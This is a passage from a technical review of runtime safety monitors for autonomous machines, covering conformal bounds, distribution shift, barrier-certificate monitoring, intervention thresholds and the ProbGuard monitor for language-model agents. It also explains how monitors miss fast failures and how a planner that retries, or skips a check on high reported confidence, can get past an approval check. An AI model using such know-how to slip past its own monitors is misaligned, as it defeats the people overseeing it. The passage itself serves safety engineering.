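Engineers may have no usable list of states for a car that steers directly from camera images. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) presents a safety predictor built from recorded runs alone. It takes a short sequence of recent images and commands and outputs the probability that the car will be safe k frames later. This does not quite give the risk of a violation within k frames, because a car that left the track and returned before the kth frame would count as safe.

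The simplest version is a single network that learns to go from images to a probability in one step. The alternative has three parts:

1. An encoder compresses each image into a few numbers (32 in the basic version).
2. A forecaster predicts how these numbers will develop over the coming frames.
3. An evaluator judges whether the predicted situation is safe.

They tested both designs on a simulated racing car that must stay on the track, a simulated cart that must keep a pole within 6 degrees of upright, and a small physical car with a camera, called a Donkey Car, that must stay in its lane. For the racing car, they recorded 240,000 samples for training and 180,000 for calibration, validation and testing. For the Donkey Car, people took 5 to 10 hours to label more than 10,000 images.

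The advantage of forecasting is clearest on the racing car. At 60 frames ahead, a single network predicted "safe" in 27% of the unsafe cases, compared with 18% for the best three-part predictor. At 180 frames, the figures were 54% and 36%. On the Donkey Car, however, the two predictors scored about the same at the longer horizons, and some three-part designs did worse than single networks.

Both designs miss too many unsafe cases for their yes-or-no answers to be reliable. Mao and colleagues therefore calibrate the probabilities on separate data, choosing among several correction methods. For the racing car, *isotonic regression* worked best. It maps the original probabilities to corrected ones using a step function that never decreases. They also put a conformal interval around each probability to bound its error. The table shows results for the best three-part predictor on the racing car,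 at the longest horizon in each test.

| System | Frames ahead | Unsafe cases predicted safe | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 180 | 36% | 0.052 | 0.0002 | 0.052 |
| Cart and pole | 30 | 28% | 0.259 | 0.011 | 0.077 |
| Donkey Car | 90 | 42% | 0.221 | 0.146 | 0.095 |

Calibration worked very well in the simulations and much less well on the physical car. Some of the paper's other figures cannot be right. For one uncalibrated network on the cart and pole, the paper reports an expected calibration error of 0.739 and a Brier score of 0.190. On the same data, a Brier score is never smaller than the square of the expected calibration error, so it should be at least 0.546.

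Forecasting also makes evaluation harder, because predicted images are blurred and distorted in ways that were absent from the evaluator's training data. On strongly distorted images of the racing car, an evaluator classified 53% of the unsafe images as safe. The team reduced this to 7% by making several altered copies of each image, for example rotated or with different contrast, and slightly adjusting the evaluator to make its outputs for the copies more consistent and more confident. They report the adjusted evaluator's error rates but not its calibration. This omission is significant because the adjustment favors confident outputs whether or not they are correct.

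The approach works only where the sensor data shows signs of danger. A camera does not show the stress inside an aircraft's wing, so no amount of image data would let a predictor warn of a structural failure. The predictor also needs many examples of unsafe behaviour, which are easy to collect in a simulator but expensive to collect on a real machine.

### Predictions in place of undecided verdicts

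All of these monitors look a limited number of steps ahead. For requirements without a deadline, however, a logical monitor may stay inconclusive forever. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) reports this problem for 43 of 97 linear temporal logic (LTL) formulas that an earlier study took from a collection of common specification patterns. Fischer's monitor instead predicts "true" or "false" with a confidence score.

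The monitor assumes that the system is a finite-state Markov chain whose current state it can observe. *Online Monitoring ω-Regular Properties in Unknown Markov Chains* (2020) had already described monitors that work without knowing the chain's size, structure or probabilities. Fischer's monitor additionally needs a lower bound q on the probability of any possible transition.

Suppose a patrol robot must keep returning to its charging dock. The monitor builds a map of the states and transitions it has seen so far. If the robot has been circling a loop that includes the dock, it would continue forever on this map, so the monitor predicts "true". If the robot left the dock and has since moved only between two other places, the monitor predicts "false". On such a map, the probability that the requirement holds is always 0 or 1, so the prediction is never ambiguous once the robot has revisited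 its current state.

The prediction may be wrong if the loop has an exit that the robot has not yet taken. Any exit has a probability of at least q. If the robot has left every state in the loop at least m times, the chance of never having taken a given exit is at most (1 − q)ᵐ. The confidence score is the inverse of this:

1 / (1 − q)ᵐ

With q = 0.1, the score is 2.9 after 10 rounds and passes 100 after 44. If exits may be as rare as one in a million rounds, reaching 100 takes about 4.6 million rounds. The method is therefore slow to provide strong evidence about systems that rarely fail, and such systems are common in safety work.

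A score of 100 means that the observed run is at least 100 times as likely under the best-fitting chain as under any chain in which the prediction could fail. It does not mean that the prediction is correct with probability 100/101. To calculate a probability, engineers would have to state how likely each chain was beforehand, which Fischer considers inappropriate for systems that people design rather than draw at random.

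The score is useful for deciding how long a test should run. Fischer estimated the share of successful runs in an artificial system where the true share was about 58%. Stopping each run at a score of 100 gave accurate estimates sooner than giving every run the same length when the loops were small. This method was less efficient with large loops because each run had to visit every state many times.

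### Risk estimates and assumption monitors

Direct estimates can give the operator a figure for safety even when an assumption is violated, which assumption monitoring cannot do. The method of Peper and colleagues, for example, returned zero for all ten shifted environments, although the agent's success rate varied widely among them. A risk estimator could distinguish these environments if its model or training data covered them.

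Assumption monitors can learn from harmless assumption violations. For example, engineers can jam an underwater vehicle's fin far from any pipeline and record the monitor's response. A predictor trained on recorded outcomes needs examples of the safety violations themselves. Skurka's team avoids real accidents by using simulation, but learning their models of one or two thousand states still took on the order of a million simulated steps. The water-tank table needed only 100 runs to estimate the perception errors, because the equations for the tanks were already known.

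An assumption monitor is also more helpful for finding the cause of an alarm. If confidence in the dynamics drops, the operator can suspect a stuck fin, and if confidence in perception drops, the operator can suspect murky water. A risk estimate of 30% doesn't distinguish between these causes. A single network gives no further clues, but with a state-based model, engineers can at least find out which likely states contribute most to the risk. The three-part image predictor can show the predicted camera images, although these don't explain why the car will leave the track.

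Assumption monitors depend entirely on the design-time proof, while image predictors don't use it. The water-tank monitor is in between. Its table comes from an exhaustive analysis of a model, but the monitor doesn't check whether the model still describes the tanks. If a tank began to leak at twice the expected rate, the table would stay the same and the reported risk could be far too low.

Engineers can close this gap by combining the two approaches. Let p be the probability that the model still applies, and g the probability of safety that the table gives, both based on the same observations. Then

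Pr(safe) ≥ p · g

This is the earlier bound p(1 − b), except that the second factor now changes with the machine's state. With p = 0.9 and g = 0.99, the machine is safe with probability at least 0.89. If g falls to 0.6 while p stays at 0.9, the machine has probably entered a dangerous state that the model describes correctly. If p falls to 0.3 instead, the table's value of 0.99 for g gives little assurance that the machine is safe.

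## Keeping the probabilities valid when conditions change

The bound p · g is reliable only if both probabilities in it are accurate. Engineers calibrate a monitor on recorded runs, so its outputs match the true probabilities only if the mission resembles those recordings. If the water is murkier than in any recorded run, an output of 0.9 may correspond to a true probability of 0.5, with no sign of the error in the output itself.

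Li and colleagues note that a monitor's calibrated confidence is no longer trustworthy once the distribution has shifted. In their relation A ⇒ G, A is now "the mission follows the same distribution as the calibration runs" and G is "the monitor is wrong in at most 5% of runs". When A is false, the 5% bound no longer applies and no other bound replaces it, so a probabilistic guarantee can lapse as completely as a proof whose assumptions fail. Rahaman (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, writes that such guarantees "collapse" after a shift.

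### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction turns recorded prediction errors into a guarantee about the next one. It works with any predictor and needs no formula for how the errors are distributed. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* describes its use in controllers, online monitors and offline verification. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, use it to predict whether a machine will satisfy a requirement in signal temporal logic. As described earlier, a run's robustness is positive if it satisfies the requirement and negative if it violates it. The method has five steps:

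1. Record many runs and divide them into training runs and K calibration runs.
2. Train a network on the training runs to predict the rest of a run from its beginning.
3. For each calibration run, calculate the robustness ρ̂ of the predicted run and the robustness ρ of the actual run. The error is R = ρ̂ − ρ, which is positive if the prediction was too optimistic.
4. Choose an acceptable error rate δ, sort the errors, and let C be the one with rank (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.
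5. During operation, predict the rest of the current run. If its predicted robustness is greater than C, report that the machine will satisfy the requirement.

With 99 calibration runs and an error rate of 5%, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so C is the 95th smallest calibration error. If the calibration runs and the current run all come from the same distribution, the current run's unknown error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 errors. With probability 95% it is among the 95 smallest, and therefore no larger than C. In that case, a predicted robustness above C means that the actual robustness is above zero.

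Suppose C is 3 metres for the underwater vehicle's distance to the edge of its safe zone. The monitor reports "safe" if the network predicts a distance of 5 metres, but draws no conclusion if it predicts 2 metres. The guarantee still holds with a poor predictor, but C is then large, so the monitor rarely reports anything useful.

The method needs at least 19 calibration runs for an error rate of 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With fewer runs, the required rank is higher than the number of runs, K, so there is no finite bound.

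Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 fighter aircraft that must not drop below 750 metres within the next two seconds. With 5,680 calibration runs, the error stayed within C in 96 of 100 test runs, close to the intended 95. The aircraft stayed high enough in every run where the monitor predicted it would. They also tested two controllers that keep a simulated car in its lane through a long left turn, using 200 calibration runs for each. The error stayed within C in 95 of 100 test runs for each controller, and the monitor wrongly predicted safety once for one of them.

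A second version of the method bounds the error of each predicted state instead of the robustness. It shows which part of a requirement the machine is likely to violate and when, but it needs far more data. For 200 future time steps, it divides the 5% by 200, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs, more than the car experiments had. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) avoids the division. It scales the errors at each time step by their usual size and keeps only the largest scaled error from each run, so that each run again contributes a single number.

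### An average, even without a shift

The 95% is an average over all the missions the machine might run. Suppose the water is clear in 90% of missions and murky in the rest. If the error stays within C in 99% of the clear missions and 59% of the murky ones, the average is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95. The guarantee is correct, but an operator who relied on the 95% figure during a murky mission would be badly mistaken.

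Zhao and colleagues suggest training a second predictor to estimate the likely error in the current situation, and widening the bound when that estimate is larger. This can reduce the difference between clear and murky water, but the guarantee is still an average.

The 5% also refers to all runs, including those for which the monitor draws no conclusion. If the monitor reports "safe" in only 10% of runs, wrong reports could make up 5% of all runs and therefore half of the "safe" reports. Lindemann and colleagues point out that their probabilities are unconditional, but this is easy to miss when a monitor displays "safe with probability 95%".

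The guaranteed probability is an average over possible sets of calibration runs as well as over future runs. A particular set of 99 runs may contain unusually small errors. If the bound is the 95th smallest error, there is about a 2.5% chance that it covers fewer than 90% of future runs. Engineers can reduce this risk by choosing a higher rank. For a 95% chance that the bound covers at least 95% of future runs, they have to use the 98th smallest error. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses this kind of calculation, which is based on the binomial distribution. The calculation requires independent runs, a slightly stronger condition than the rank argument assumes.

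### Allowing for a limited shift

Engineers can make the bound tolerate some distribution shift if they know how large the shift can be. A common measure is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the distance is 0.02, the probability of any event differs by at most 2 percentage points between the two distributions.

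"The error is at most C" is such an event. If it has probability 0.95 under the calibration conditions and the distance is at most ε, it has probability at least 0.95 − ε during the mission. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves this simple rule for a problem outside robotics, and it applies here too. To restore the original 95%, engineers have to choose C as if they wanted 95% + ε. In Zhao and colleagues' method, the rank becomes

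(K + 1)(1 − δ + ε), rounded up.

The table shows the effect for 99 runs and an error rate of 5%. The last column gives the approximate bound if the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 metre.

| Allowed shift ε | Rank of C | Approximate bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95th | 1.64 m |
| 0.01 | 96th | 1.75 m |
| 0.02 | 97th | 1.88 m |
| 0.03 | 98th | 2.05 m |
| 0.04 | 99th (the largest) | 2.33 m |
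| 0.05 or more | None | No finite bound |

More data cannot help in the last row, because a shift of 0.05 could turn 5% of the runs into a kind that never occurred during calibration, with errors of any size. For the same reason, a monitor with an error rate of 0.1% can tolerate only shifts below 0.001. Smaller shifts are therefore enough to invalidate the guarantees of low error rates that matter most in safety work.

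Total variation also makes small physical changes look large. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a simulated robot arm picks up a box, shows it to a human inspector and puts it down elsewhere. The box starts somewhere in a 20 cm square, which the team shifted by 1 cm along both axes. The two squares overlap by 0.95² = 90.25%, so the distance between the distributions of starting positions is almost 0.1. With an error rate of 5%, that distance alone would rule out a finite bound.

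The team chose an error rate of 20% and measured the shift in the prediction errors, which can't exceed the shift in the runs. The measured shift was about 0.05 for the main version of the method. In a simpler test based on the F-16, the team increased the standard deviation of the random variation in altitude from 3 to 3.5 feet and estimated a shift of 0.142. The ordinary bound on the robustness then fell short of the intended 80% coverage, while the enlarged bound achieved it.

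Zhao and colleagues estimated the shift for the robot arm from 800 runs in each setting, to validate their method. They describe ε as a "tuning parameter" in practice. An engineer who had 800 runs from the new setting could simply calibrate the monitor on them, but usually the engineer has no data to support a value of ε. The engineer then assumes that conditions have changed by no more than ε, which is a weaker assumption than that nothing has changed.

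### Shifts that appear during operation

The monitor itself can cause a shift. If an alarm makes the underwater vehicle turn away from the pipe earlier than it did in the calibration runs, the vehicle will meet different situations and its prediction errors may change. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* addresses a similar problem: when robots update their safety margins using calibrated errors, the new margins change how they move, which can invalidate the calibration. To account for this change, the paper compares the errors before and after an update under the same random events.

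Another approach adjusts the bound throughout the mission. *Adaptive* conformal methods widen the bound after an error exceeds it and narrow it again when predictions are good. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) also accounts for how much harm each error could do, so the bound widens most after dangerous errors. These methods need no limit on the shift, but they react only after an error, and the first error may cause a collision. They also require the true outcome, which is not always available. A vehicle can soon measure where it has moved, but it may never have evidence that its detector missed an obstacle.

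Some conformal monitors can help detect a change in conditions. Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, built one for a network that recognises traffic signs. For each possible sign, the monitor calculates the share of calibration examples that fitted their correct label no better than the new image fits that sign. It keeps every sign whose share is greater than δ. If several signs remain, the monitor raises an alarm. If none remains, the image may be unlike anything in the data. Because an empty result leaves out the correct sign, it should occur for at most a share δ of images under calibration conditions. If 10% of results are empty when δ is 1%, conditions have probably changed.

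Rahaman's method uses a diffusion model, a network that generates artificial data, to prepare for changed environments. A shift-tolerant conformal bound allows for differences between the generated and real data. The tests took place in a simulator. For a real mission, the engineer would still need a limit on how much the generated data can differ from real data.

### Checking a probabilistic model against new data

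When engineers can collect data at the new site before a mission, they can test the model instead of guessing how much has changed. Peper and colleagues did this for the model described earlier, in which each perception error has a range of possible probabilities. They divided the simulated agent's surroundings into 576 square tiles and recorded 200 estimates of the waypoint's position from each. They then set the ranges using exact confidence intervals for the frequency of each error.

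The Bayesian calculation described earlier checks whether the ranges hold in a new environment, but too little data can make an unchanged environment look changed. The calculation starts by treating all error rates as equally likely, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary observation of each possible error. In the hill-climbing car example, one state has 28 observations and eleven possible error sizes, so an error that never occurred still gets an average probability of 1/(28 + 11) = 2.6%. If the verified model allows at most 2% for this error, the result will count against the model. With 2,800 observations, the average probability would be 0.04%.

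In the results mentioned earlier, the method separated the four unchanged environments (at least 0.65) from the ten shifted ones (zero). But the comparison left out shifts between 0 and 2.45 units, because Peper and colleagues could not establish whether the model still covered them. The agent succeeds if it comes within 2 units of the waypoint, so every shift tested was larger than that distance. The experiment does not show whether the method would detect a smaller shift that still matters.

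Tile size also affects the result. In one comparison using the same agent, halving the tile width from one unit raised the verified probability of success from 0.036 to 0.9998. The probability that the model fitted the data fell slightly, from 0.46 to 0.41. A low combined figure can therefore result from a coarse model as well as from a dangerous environment.

### Watching a certificate continuously

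A test before the mission cannot detect a change that happens later. Repeating an ordinary statistical test during the mission raises the number of false alarms, because each repetition can produce one. The betting test that Giacobbe and colleagues use avoids this, because its limit on false alarms covers the whole run. Statisticians call such a test *anytime-valid*.

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, use such a test to watch a safety certificate that engineers have learned from data. A *barrier certificate* is a function B of the machine's state with three properties:

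- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- While the machine is in the safe region, the expected value of B does not increase from one step to the next.

If B is 0.02 at the start, the machine enters an unsafe state with probability at most 2%. When B is a trained network, the third property may fail because the environment has changed, or it may never have held.

As in the earlier test, the monitor starts with a wealth of 1, but here it bets that B will rise. At each step it multiplies its wealth by

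1 + λ(Bₜ₊₁ − Bₜ)

where λ is the size of the bet. If λ = 4 and B rises from 0.20 to 0.22, the wealth grows by 8%. The alarm threshold is again 1/α, where α is the limit on false alarms.

The monitor chooses its bet λ before each step by dividing the sum of the recent changes in B by the sum of their squares. Steady rises lead to large bets. If the recent changes add up to a fall, the monitor does not bet. Older changes count for less because an early fall in B could otherwise hide a later rise. The monitor also caps the bet at 1/B to keep the wealth from becoming negative.

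Cao and colleagues tested two systems with valid certificates, using α = 0.05 and a million runs for each. Even from the worst of 1,000 starting states, 0.9% of runs caused a false alarm. They then tested two systems with invalid certificates, and the alarm rate exceeded 5% from about 80% of the starting states. With a simpler monitor that tracks only how much B has grown since the start, the rate exceeded 5% from about 20% of them.

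They also used the monitor on a robot arm controlled by a large pretrained network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate and put a wine bottle on a rack. In 180 runs, they introduced faults, such as rotating the movement commands or pushing the hand with a constant force. A run was unsafe if the arm left its permitted workspace. If the monitor raised an alarm, the arm stopped. They compared three thresholds with α = 0.1. The last column gives the theoretical limit on the share of runs with a false alarm.

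| Alarm threshold | Unsafe runs | Limit on false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 46.1% | – |
| High at first, then falling to 10 | 36.1% | 10% |
| Always 10 | 22.2% | 10% |
| Low at first, then rising to 10 | 10.6% | 27% |

The best result therefore had a much weaker guarantee than α suggests, although no fault-free run triggered an alarm. Stopping the arm hardly affected how often it completed its task, but only because the faults had already reduced its success rate to 6.7%. In one run with the wine bottle, the alarm came at step 154, and without it the arm would have left the workspace at step 206. Calculating B and updating the monitor took 0.43 milliseconds per step.

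The monitor missed some fast failures, in which the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps. The limit on the bets helps explain this, because if B rises without interruption, the wealth cannot grow by a larger factor than B does. A steady rise from 0.3 to 1 multiplies the wealth by at most 3.3, which is below even the lowest threshold in the table.

An alarm also doesn't mean an accident is coming. On one of the systems with an invalid certificate, 47% of runs caused an alarm but none became unsafe. Calculating B also requires knowing the machine's state. Cao and colleagues leave systems with hidden states to future work, so the test does not yet solve the problem of unreliable perception.

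### Errors that accumulate with repeated use

The limit on false alarms applies to a single run. With a 5% limit, the expected number of false alarms over 100 runs is at most five. To keep the probability of any false alarm in all 100 runs below 5%, the monitor could use α = 0.0005 for each run, but this raises the threshold from 20 to 2,000, so real violations take longer to detect.

Repetition is more dangerous when a monitor decides which actions a machine may take. Many learned planners propose one action after another until a check accepts one. Suppose the check wrongly accepts 1% of unsafe actions. If the planner proposes 50 unsafe actions and the errors are independent, the probability that the check accepts at least one of them is

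1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5%.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* that the planner does not have to be malicious for this to happen. It only has to propose varied actions and try again after each rejection. The probability stays at 1% if the same error affects all 50 checks, and rises to 50% if no two errors ever coincide.

To fix this, they have the monitor approve a whole set of actions at once, before the planner chooses. The monitor first estimates a set of states that should contain the machine's true state, then approves only the actions that are safe in all of them. If it estimates that the underwater vehicle is between 14 and 18 metres from the pipe, it does not approve a turn that is safe at 18 metres but not at 14. An unsafe action can then be approved only if the true state lies outside the estimated set, however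 many actions the planner tries.

Let Γ be the probability that the true state is ever outside the estimated set during the mission, and η the remaining risk in the design-time proof, including the proof for the backup. If the monitor calculates the approved actions exactly, without random sampling, the probability of a safety violation is at most

Γ + η.

With Γ = 1% and η = 0.1%, the limit is 1.1% for the whole mission. Wan and colleagues prove that it applies to every possible planner, even one that has access to the true state and selects the worst approved action. They also prove the converse for the approval step, that a limit on wrongly accepted actions can hold for every planner only if it holds for the approved set as a whole. Engineers can therefore replace the planner without repeating the safety argument, as long as the planner cannot bypass the check, for example through a rule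 that skips it when the planner's reported confidence is high.

The estimated set has to contain all state variables together. The underwater vehicle's model has eight. If each has its own 95% interval and the errors are independent, all eight intervals are correct only 66% of the time. The set must also be reliable at every step of the mission and under every planner. A conformal bound computed from runs with one planner is not guaranteed to hold under another, because changing the planner causes a distribution shift by steering the machine into different situations.

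The price is that the monitor may reject many safe actions. Wan and colleagues prove a limit on how far better checking can reduce this. Consider an action that is safe in one state and unsafe in another, and let d be the total variation distance between the sensor data that the two states produce. If the monitor approves the action with probability at most a in the unsafe state, and rejects it with probability b in the safe state, then

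a + b + d ≥ 1.

Suppose the sensor data are nearly the same whether the action is safe or unsafe, with d = 0.1. If the monitor may approve an unsafe action at most 1% of the time, it must reject a safe one at least 89% of the time.

### Does every monitor need another monitor?

Engineers monitor a proof's assumptions, then test whether the monitor's data still apply, and that test has assumptions too. Adding more tests can't remove every assumption, because no monitor can confirm everything it relies on. In practice, though, the assumptions can become easier to justify from one level to the next. A conformal monitor relies on the mission resembling its calibration runs. The betting test uses no calibration runs, and its limit on false alarms holds in any weather, as long as the monitor has the machine's true state and calculates B correctly.

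There is no comparable end point for missed violations. How soon the betting test detects an invalid certificate depends on how the violation affects B, and Cao and colleagues do not prove a limit on the delay. Adding another test would raise the same question about that test and bring more false alarms. Three tests, each with a 5% limit on false alarms, could together interrupt up to 15% of runs needlessly.

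The inequality a + b + d ≥ 1 shows when adding another level of monitoring is pointless. If two situations produce the same sensor data, monitors that receive only these data can't distinguish them, however many monitors there are. Another level helps only if it adds information, for example from a different kind of sensor or from comparing earlier predictions with what happened.

When no such information is available, the remaining options in Wan and colleagues' framework are design decisions. Engineers can prove in advance that the dangerous situation cannot arise, or the machine can choose an action that is safe in every situation it cannot rule out. If no such action exists, the backup takes over. The backup's safety depends on an argument made at design time, which leaves its own risk η that the operator has to accept.

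This stops the regress only if the backup doesn't depend on the assumption in doubt. A backup controller that uses the same model of the fins doesn't protect against a stuck fin. An underwater vehicle can instead drop a weight and float to the surface, which requires neither the fins nor the sonar.

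## Deciding when to intervene

When the underwater vehicle drops its weight and floats to the surface, the inspection is over, and the vehicle could still hit something on the way up. Engineers therefore have to decide how much risk justifies using the backup.

### The intervention threshold

Let r be the risk if the machine carries on, and b the risk if the backup takes over. Let L be the loss from a safety violation and C the cost of intervening, in the same units. The expected costs are

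- carrying on: r · L
- intervening: C + b · L

Intervening is cheaper when r · L > C + b · L. Dividing by L gives the threshold:

r > C/L + b

If L = 1,000, C = 5 and b = 0.001, the threshold is 0.005 + 0.001 = 0.006. At a risk of 0.01, the expected loss is 10 from carrying on and 6 from intervening, so the backup should take over. At a risk of 0.004, the expected loss from carrying on falls to 4, so the system should carry on. Users of weather forecasts apply the same rule, without b, to decide whether to take a precaution.

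*Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) uses this trade-off to train a switch for a drone with six rotors. The penalty is 1 if the drone leaves its permitted area and α if the switch deploys a parachute, so α corresponds to C/L. Deploying the parachute ends the flight, but a drone that carries on can still deploy it a second later. So r should be the risk of carrying on for now with the option of intervening later. Training on whole simulated flights accounts for this option.

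An assumption monitor outputs a confidence p that the safety assumptions hold, and engineers first have to convert it into a risk. If s is the probability that the system stays safe when the assumptions fail, the risk is (1 − s)(1 − p). At p = 0.99, the risk is 0.0094 for the underwater vehicle (s = 0.06), which is above the threshold of 0.006, but only 0.0005 for a system with s = 0.95. If s is unknown, the cautious choice is to treat 1 − p as the risk and intervene whenever p falls below 0.994.

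Few monitors are accurate enough for such a threshold. The best of the four assumption monitors that Ruchkin and colleagues tested had an expected calibration error of 0.021, more than three times the threshold. Checking the accuracy also takes a lot of data. Even 500 independent cases without a violation show only that the risk is below about 0.006, at 95% confidence. Zheng and colleagues stress that a threshold estimated from tests is empirical evidence, not a formal guarantee.

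### The price of a conservative monitor

Suppose a machine faces 1,000 separate decisions. The true risk is 0.001 in 900 of them, 0.004 in 90 and 0.05 in 10. One monitor reports these risks correctly, while a conservative one reports twice the true risk. Both use an intervention threshold of 0.006.

| | Correct risks | Doubled risks |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 10 | 100 |
| Expected violations | 1.27 | 1.00 |
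| Expected total cost | 1,320 | 1,500 |

The conservative monitor prevents about a fifth of the violations but intervenes ten times as often. Most alarms are false with either monitor. Even at a risk of 0.05, 19 out of 20 interventions turn out to be unnecessary, and with the conservative monitor 99 out of 100 do. A high share of false alarms therefore doesn't prove that a threshold is wrong.

Doubling the estimated risk has the same effect as raising L from 1,000 to 2,500, since both move the threshold for the true risk to 0.003. Engineers who want more caution can raise L, which lets others see and question the choice. A conservative monitor still protects against unmeasured calibration errors.

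Too much caution can also make the machine less safe. A monitor that overstates the risk tenfold switches to the backup when the true risk is 0.0006, which is lower than the backup's own risk of 0.001.

### Lead time

An alarm is useful only if the backup can still prevent the violation. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that, because of inertia and delays, the backup may already be bound to fail when it takes over. The system must therefore switch while the backup can still recover, which may be well before the machine leaves the safe states. Nigam and Talcott (2023), in *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, split this requirement into two properties to prove: the monitor checks the system often enough, and the system can recover within a time limit.

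A car driving at 20 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 5 seconds to stop. If its monitor runs every 0.5 seconds and takes 0.1 seconds to compute a result, the monitor has to predict at least 5.6 seconds ahead.

Predictions become less reliable much further ahead, as they did for the simulated racing car. Knowing what a machine is trying to do can help. In the slides *Predictive Runtime Monitoring of Autonomous Systems*, Sankaranarayanan first predicts an aircraft's position 4 and 6 seconds ahead by extrapolating its motion. Inferring the aircraft's goal as well, such as reaching a place while avoiding a mountain, makes predictions more accurate over longer horizons.

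Risk also adds up over time. If the probability of a violation is 0.1% in each second, the risk is 0.5% over 5 seconds but almost 6% over a minute. With a threshold of 0.6%, a monitor that predicts risk a minute ahead would never let the machine operate. The backup could deal with most of that risk later, so a simple monitor should predict only a little further ahead than the time the backup needs to act.

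### Graded responses

An autonomous system usually has options other than stopping. Zheng and colleagues suggest that as uncertainty grows, the system could first tighten its operating conditions, then block individual actions, and finally hand control to the backup.

The same cost comparison shows when each response is best. Suppose that slowing down costs 1 and halves the risk. With the earlier numbers, the expected costs are

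- carrying on: 1,000r
- slowing down: 1 + 500r
- stopping: 5 + 1 = 6

Carrying on has the lowest expected loss when the risk is below 0.002, slowing down when it is between 0.002 and 0.01, and stopping when it is above 0.01. Adding the option to slow down raises the threshold for stopping from 0.006 to 0.01, so the machine stops less often.

The machine can also gather more observations. Suppose there is a 12% chance that an object lies ahead, and that the risk is 0.05 if the object is there and zero if it isn't. The overall risk is 0.12 × 0.05 = 0.006, so carrying on and stopping both cost 6. If a second look costs 0.5 and shows for certain whether the object is there, the machine has to stop only 12% of the time, and the expected cost falls to 0.5 + 0.12 × 6 = 1.22. This works only if there is time for a second look and looking is itself safe. The benefit also depends on the source of the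 risk. If the machine already knows that the object is there and that the risk is 0.006, a second look doesn't help.

Doctors face a similar choice. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a 1980 model with two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor neither tests nor treats below the lower threshold, tests between the two, and treats without further tests above the upper one.

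A machine can also request information from a person, but how long the answer takes depends on how many other machines are making requests.

### Switching back

With a single threshold, a risk that fluctuates between 0.0058 and 0.0062 would make the machine switch controllers repeatedly. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in filters that correct unsafe commands. Near the edge of the safe region, small changes turn the correction on and off rapidly, which worsens the machine's performance and wears out its motors. Rapid switching can also make a machine unstable, even when each controller is stable on its own. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore keeps the backup in control for a minimum time.

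Another remedy is to use two thresholds, a higher one for switching to the backup and a lower one for switching back. Suppose that 3 of the 5 units of cost come from the switch itself and 2 from a period of slower work under the backup. Once the backup is running, keeping it for another period adds only the 2 units plus its own expected loss of 1, so returning to the main controller is better only when 1,000r is below 3. The backup therefore takes over at a risk of 0.006, and the main controller resumes at 0.003. Between the two thresholds, whichever controller is running continues.

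*SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming safe robots, uses regions in place of probabilities, with a stricter "safer" region inside the safe one. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) bases the return partly on how fast the safety margin h is changing. If a step lasts η seconds and the main controller should stay in charge for about m steps, the condition is

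h ≥ m · η · |rate of change of h|

With steps of 0.1 seconds, m = 10 and a rate of 2 metres per second, the margin must be at least 2 metres. This rule is only a rough prediction, but returning too early does not endanger the machine, because the check that triggers the backup stays active.

### Warnings about an AI agent's behaviour

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) applies a probability threshold to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses one action after another. One example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. Engineers describe each situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". ProbGuard counts how often recorded runs move from one combination of facts to another and builds a Markov chain from these counts. In the stove example, an agent in the kitchen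 with the stove off turned it on in 31 of 184 recorded steps, so this transition gets a probability of about 17%.

The method can add one imaginary observation to each transition that the engineers consider possible, so that it doesn't treat every unseen transition as impossible. PRISM then calculates the probability that the agent never reaches an unsafe state. If this probability falls below a threshold θ, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its instructions. A higher θ makes the monitor stricter.

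Wang and colleagues tested *ProbGuard* on simulated household tasks and in a driving simulator. The driving software, Apollo, combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. The table shows the average number of seconds between the alarm and the violation in seven driving scenarios.

| Violation | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow-light rule | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
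| Red-light rule, first scenario | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| Collision, first scenario | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| Red-light rule, second scenario | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| Red-light rule, third scenario | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| Collision, second scenario | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| Traffic-jam rule | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| **False alarms on safe runs** | **0%** | **75%** | **100%** |

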